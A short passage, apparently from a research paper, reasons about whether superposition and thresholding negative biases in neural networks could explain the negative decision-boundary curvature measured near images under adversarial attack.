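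Superposition could also bend the boundary, but the curvature could have either sign. Gorton and Lewis note that networks can suppress weak interference with negative biases, which keep a unit off until its input passes a threshold. Each threshold creates a crease in the boundary. If an attack switches on units that favour the other class, the boundary bends around the image at those creases. If it switches off units that favour the image's own class, the boundary bulges towards the image. Superposition would produce the measured negative curvature only if the second kind of crease outweighed the first near the closest boundary point.
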